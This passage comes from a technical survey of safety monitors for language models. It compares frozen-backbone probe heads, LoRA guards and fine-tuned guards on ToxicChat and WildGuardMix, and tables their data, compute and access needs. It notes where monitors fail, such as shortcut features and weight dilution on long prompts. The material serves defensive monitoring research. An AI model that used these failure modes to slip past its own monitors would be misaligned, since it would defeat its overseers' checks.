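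The method fails if fine-tuning never produces the right feature. Kirichenko and colleagues joined handwritten digits to photos of cars and trucks. When the digit perfectly predicted the label in training, a head trained on balanced data still predicted the photo's class poorly. A monitor can have an equally perfect shortcut if all the attacks in its training data come from one dataset, but its pretrained backbone starts with some useful features.

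O'Neill and colleagues tried a related approach on guards. They first trained a small text encoder on a million synthetic examples covering about 251,000 policies, then trained a head for each new policy. On four new tasks, training only the head gave a higher average F1 than fine-tuning the whole model. Guards without the broad initial training needed full fine-tuning to do well. The best guards with that training also needed fewer than 1,000 examples for a new policy, compared with up to 5,000 for guards without it. The four tasks came from the company's own benchmark, so the approach needs outside tests. Still, the result suggests that a backbone can be worth training on varied data even if a builder later freezes it for narrower tasks.

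### Learning which layers and tokens to use

Meyoyan and Del Corro's head weights all the layers of a frozen model and also learns which tokens to use. It combines the tokens within each layer into one vector, then combines the layers' vectors.

The simplest trained version, with about 100,000 trained parameters, gives each vector x_i a score of tanh(w·x_i) and a weight proportional to the exponential of that score. A larger version, with 35 million, uses multi-head self-attention, which lets each token's contribution depend on the other tokens.

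The table gives F1 scores for these heads on a frozen Llama-3.2-3B and for two adapted guards, WildGuard and LR-Guard. WildGuard is a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model. LR-Guard, from *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), is a LoRA monitor built on Llama-3.1-8B. The last column gives scores on ToxicChat after training on WildGuardMix.

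| Monitor | ToxicChat | WildGuardMix | WildGuardMix → ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, simple pooling | 73.5 | 82.8 | 53.3 |
| Frozen, learned scores | 80.5 | 86.0 | 64.8 |
| Frozen, self-attention | 84.5 | 88.6 | 72.9 |
| LR-Guard (LoRA) | 83.7 | 88.9 | 69.3 |
| WildGuard (fine-tuned) | not reported | 88.9 | 70.8 |

The self-attention head roughly matched the adapted guards on familiar data and scored slightly higher on the new dataset, despite its smaller backbone. The two studies may have used different subsets of ToxicChat, so small differences mean little. LR-Guard's main adapter trains about 42 million weights, not many more than the self-attention head. The comparison suggests a builder can often put the extra trained capacity in the head instead of the backbone. It doesn't show that training fewer weights improves generalization, and among the frozen monitors, the largest head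 transferred best.

On ToxicChat, the three heads ranked in the same order on two other backbones, GPT-OSS-20B (best F1 score 86.2) and Qwen3-30B-A3B (best F1 score 83.8).

A self-attention head adds more overhead than a linear probe but much less than a second model. In Meyoyan and Del Corro's timings, the chat model alone took 26 milliseconds to process a prompt and write one token. The self-attention head raised this to 40 milliseconds, and running WildGuard first raised it to 100. Peak memory was 7.0 gigabytes with the head and 21.1 with WildGuard.

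The learned scores probably work less well on long inputs. The tanh function keeps each score between −1 and 1, so one token can have at most e² (about 7.4) times the weight of another. In a 1,000-token prompt, 20 revealing tokens can therefore have at most 13% of the total weight. Kramár and colleagues' windowed heads avoid this kind of dilution.

*AISA* (2026) trains linear classifiers on individual attention heads, adding only about 4,000 parameters, and uses their scores to steer the model towards refusals. *HyperSafe* (2026) attaches a small side network to a frozen fine-tuned model and fits the network to that model using activations from calibration prompts. The side network then produces a safety score.

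### What each option needs

| Option | Labelled data | Extra computation | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification suffix | As for an ordinary probe, or less | About 29 tokens per check | The monitored model's activations and saved intermediate results |
| SAE probe | As for an ordinary probe | Billions of tokens to train the SAE; little in use | Activations from one layer |
| Weight averaging | A fine-tuning set, plus varied data to choose α | One fine-tuning run; none in use | Original and fine-tuned weights |
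| Last-layer retraining | A fine-tuning set, plus a small balanced set | One fine-tuning run and a short second stage; none in use | The fine-tuned backbone's final activations |
| Broad training, then a new head | A million synthetic examples, then under 1,000 per policy | One large training run | The guard's weights |
| Learned layers and tokens | Thousands of examples in the published tests | About 14 milliseconds per prompt for the largest head | Activations from every layer and token |

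Using activations from every layer can create a storage problem during training. For a 512-token prompt, Llama-3.2-3B produces about 46 million activation values, which take up 91 megabytes at 16 bits each. Storing the activations for 10,000 such prompts would take about 900 gigabytes. A builder can avoid this by recomputing the activations during training, but then loses much of the speed that makes it practical to try many heads.

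A builder who has access to the monitored model only through an ordinary text interface can't add a probe to it. They can still apply any of these methods to a separate open model, but this means running a second model.
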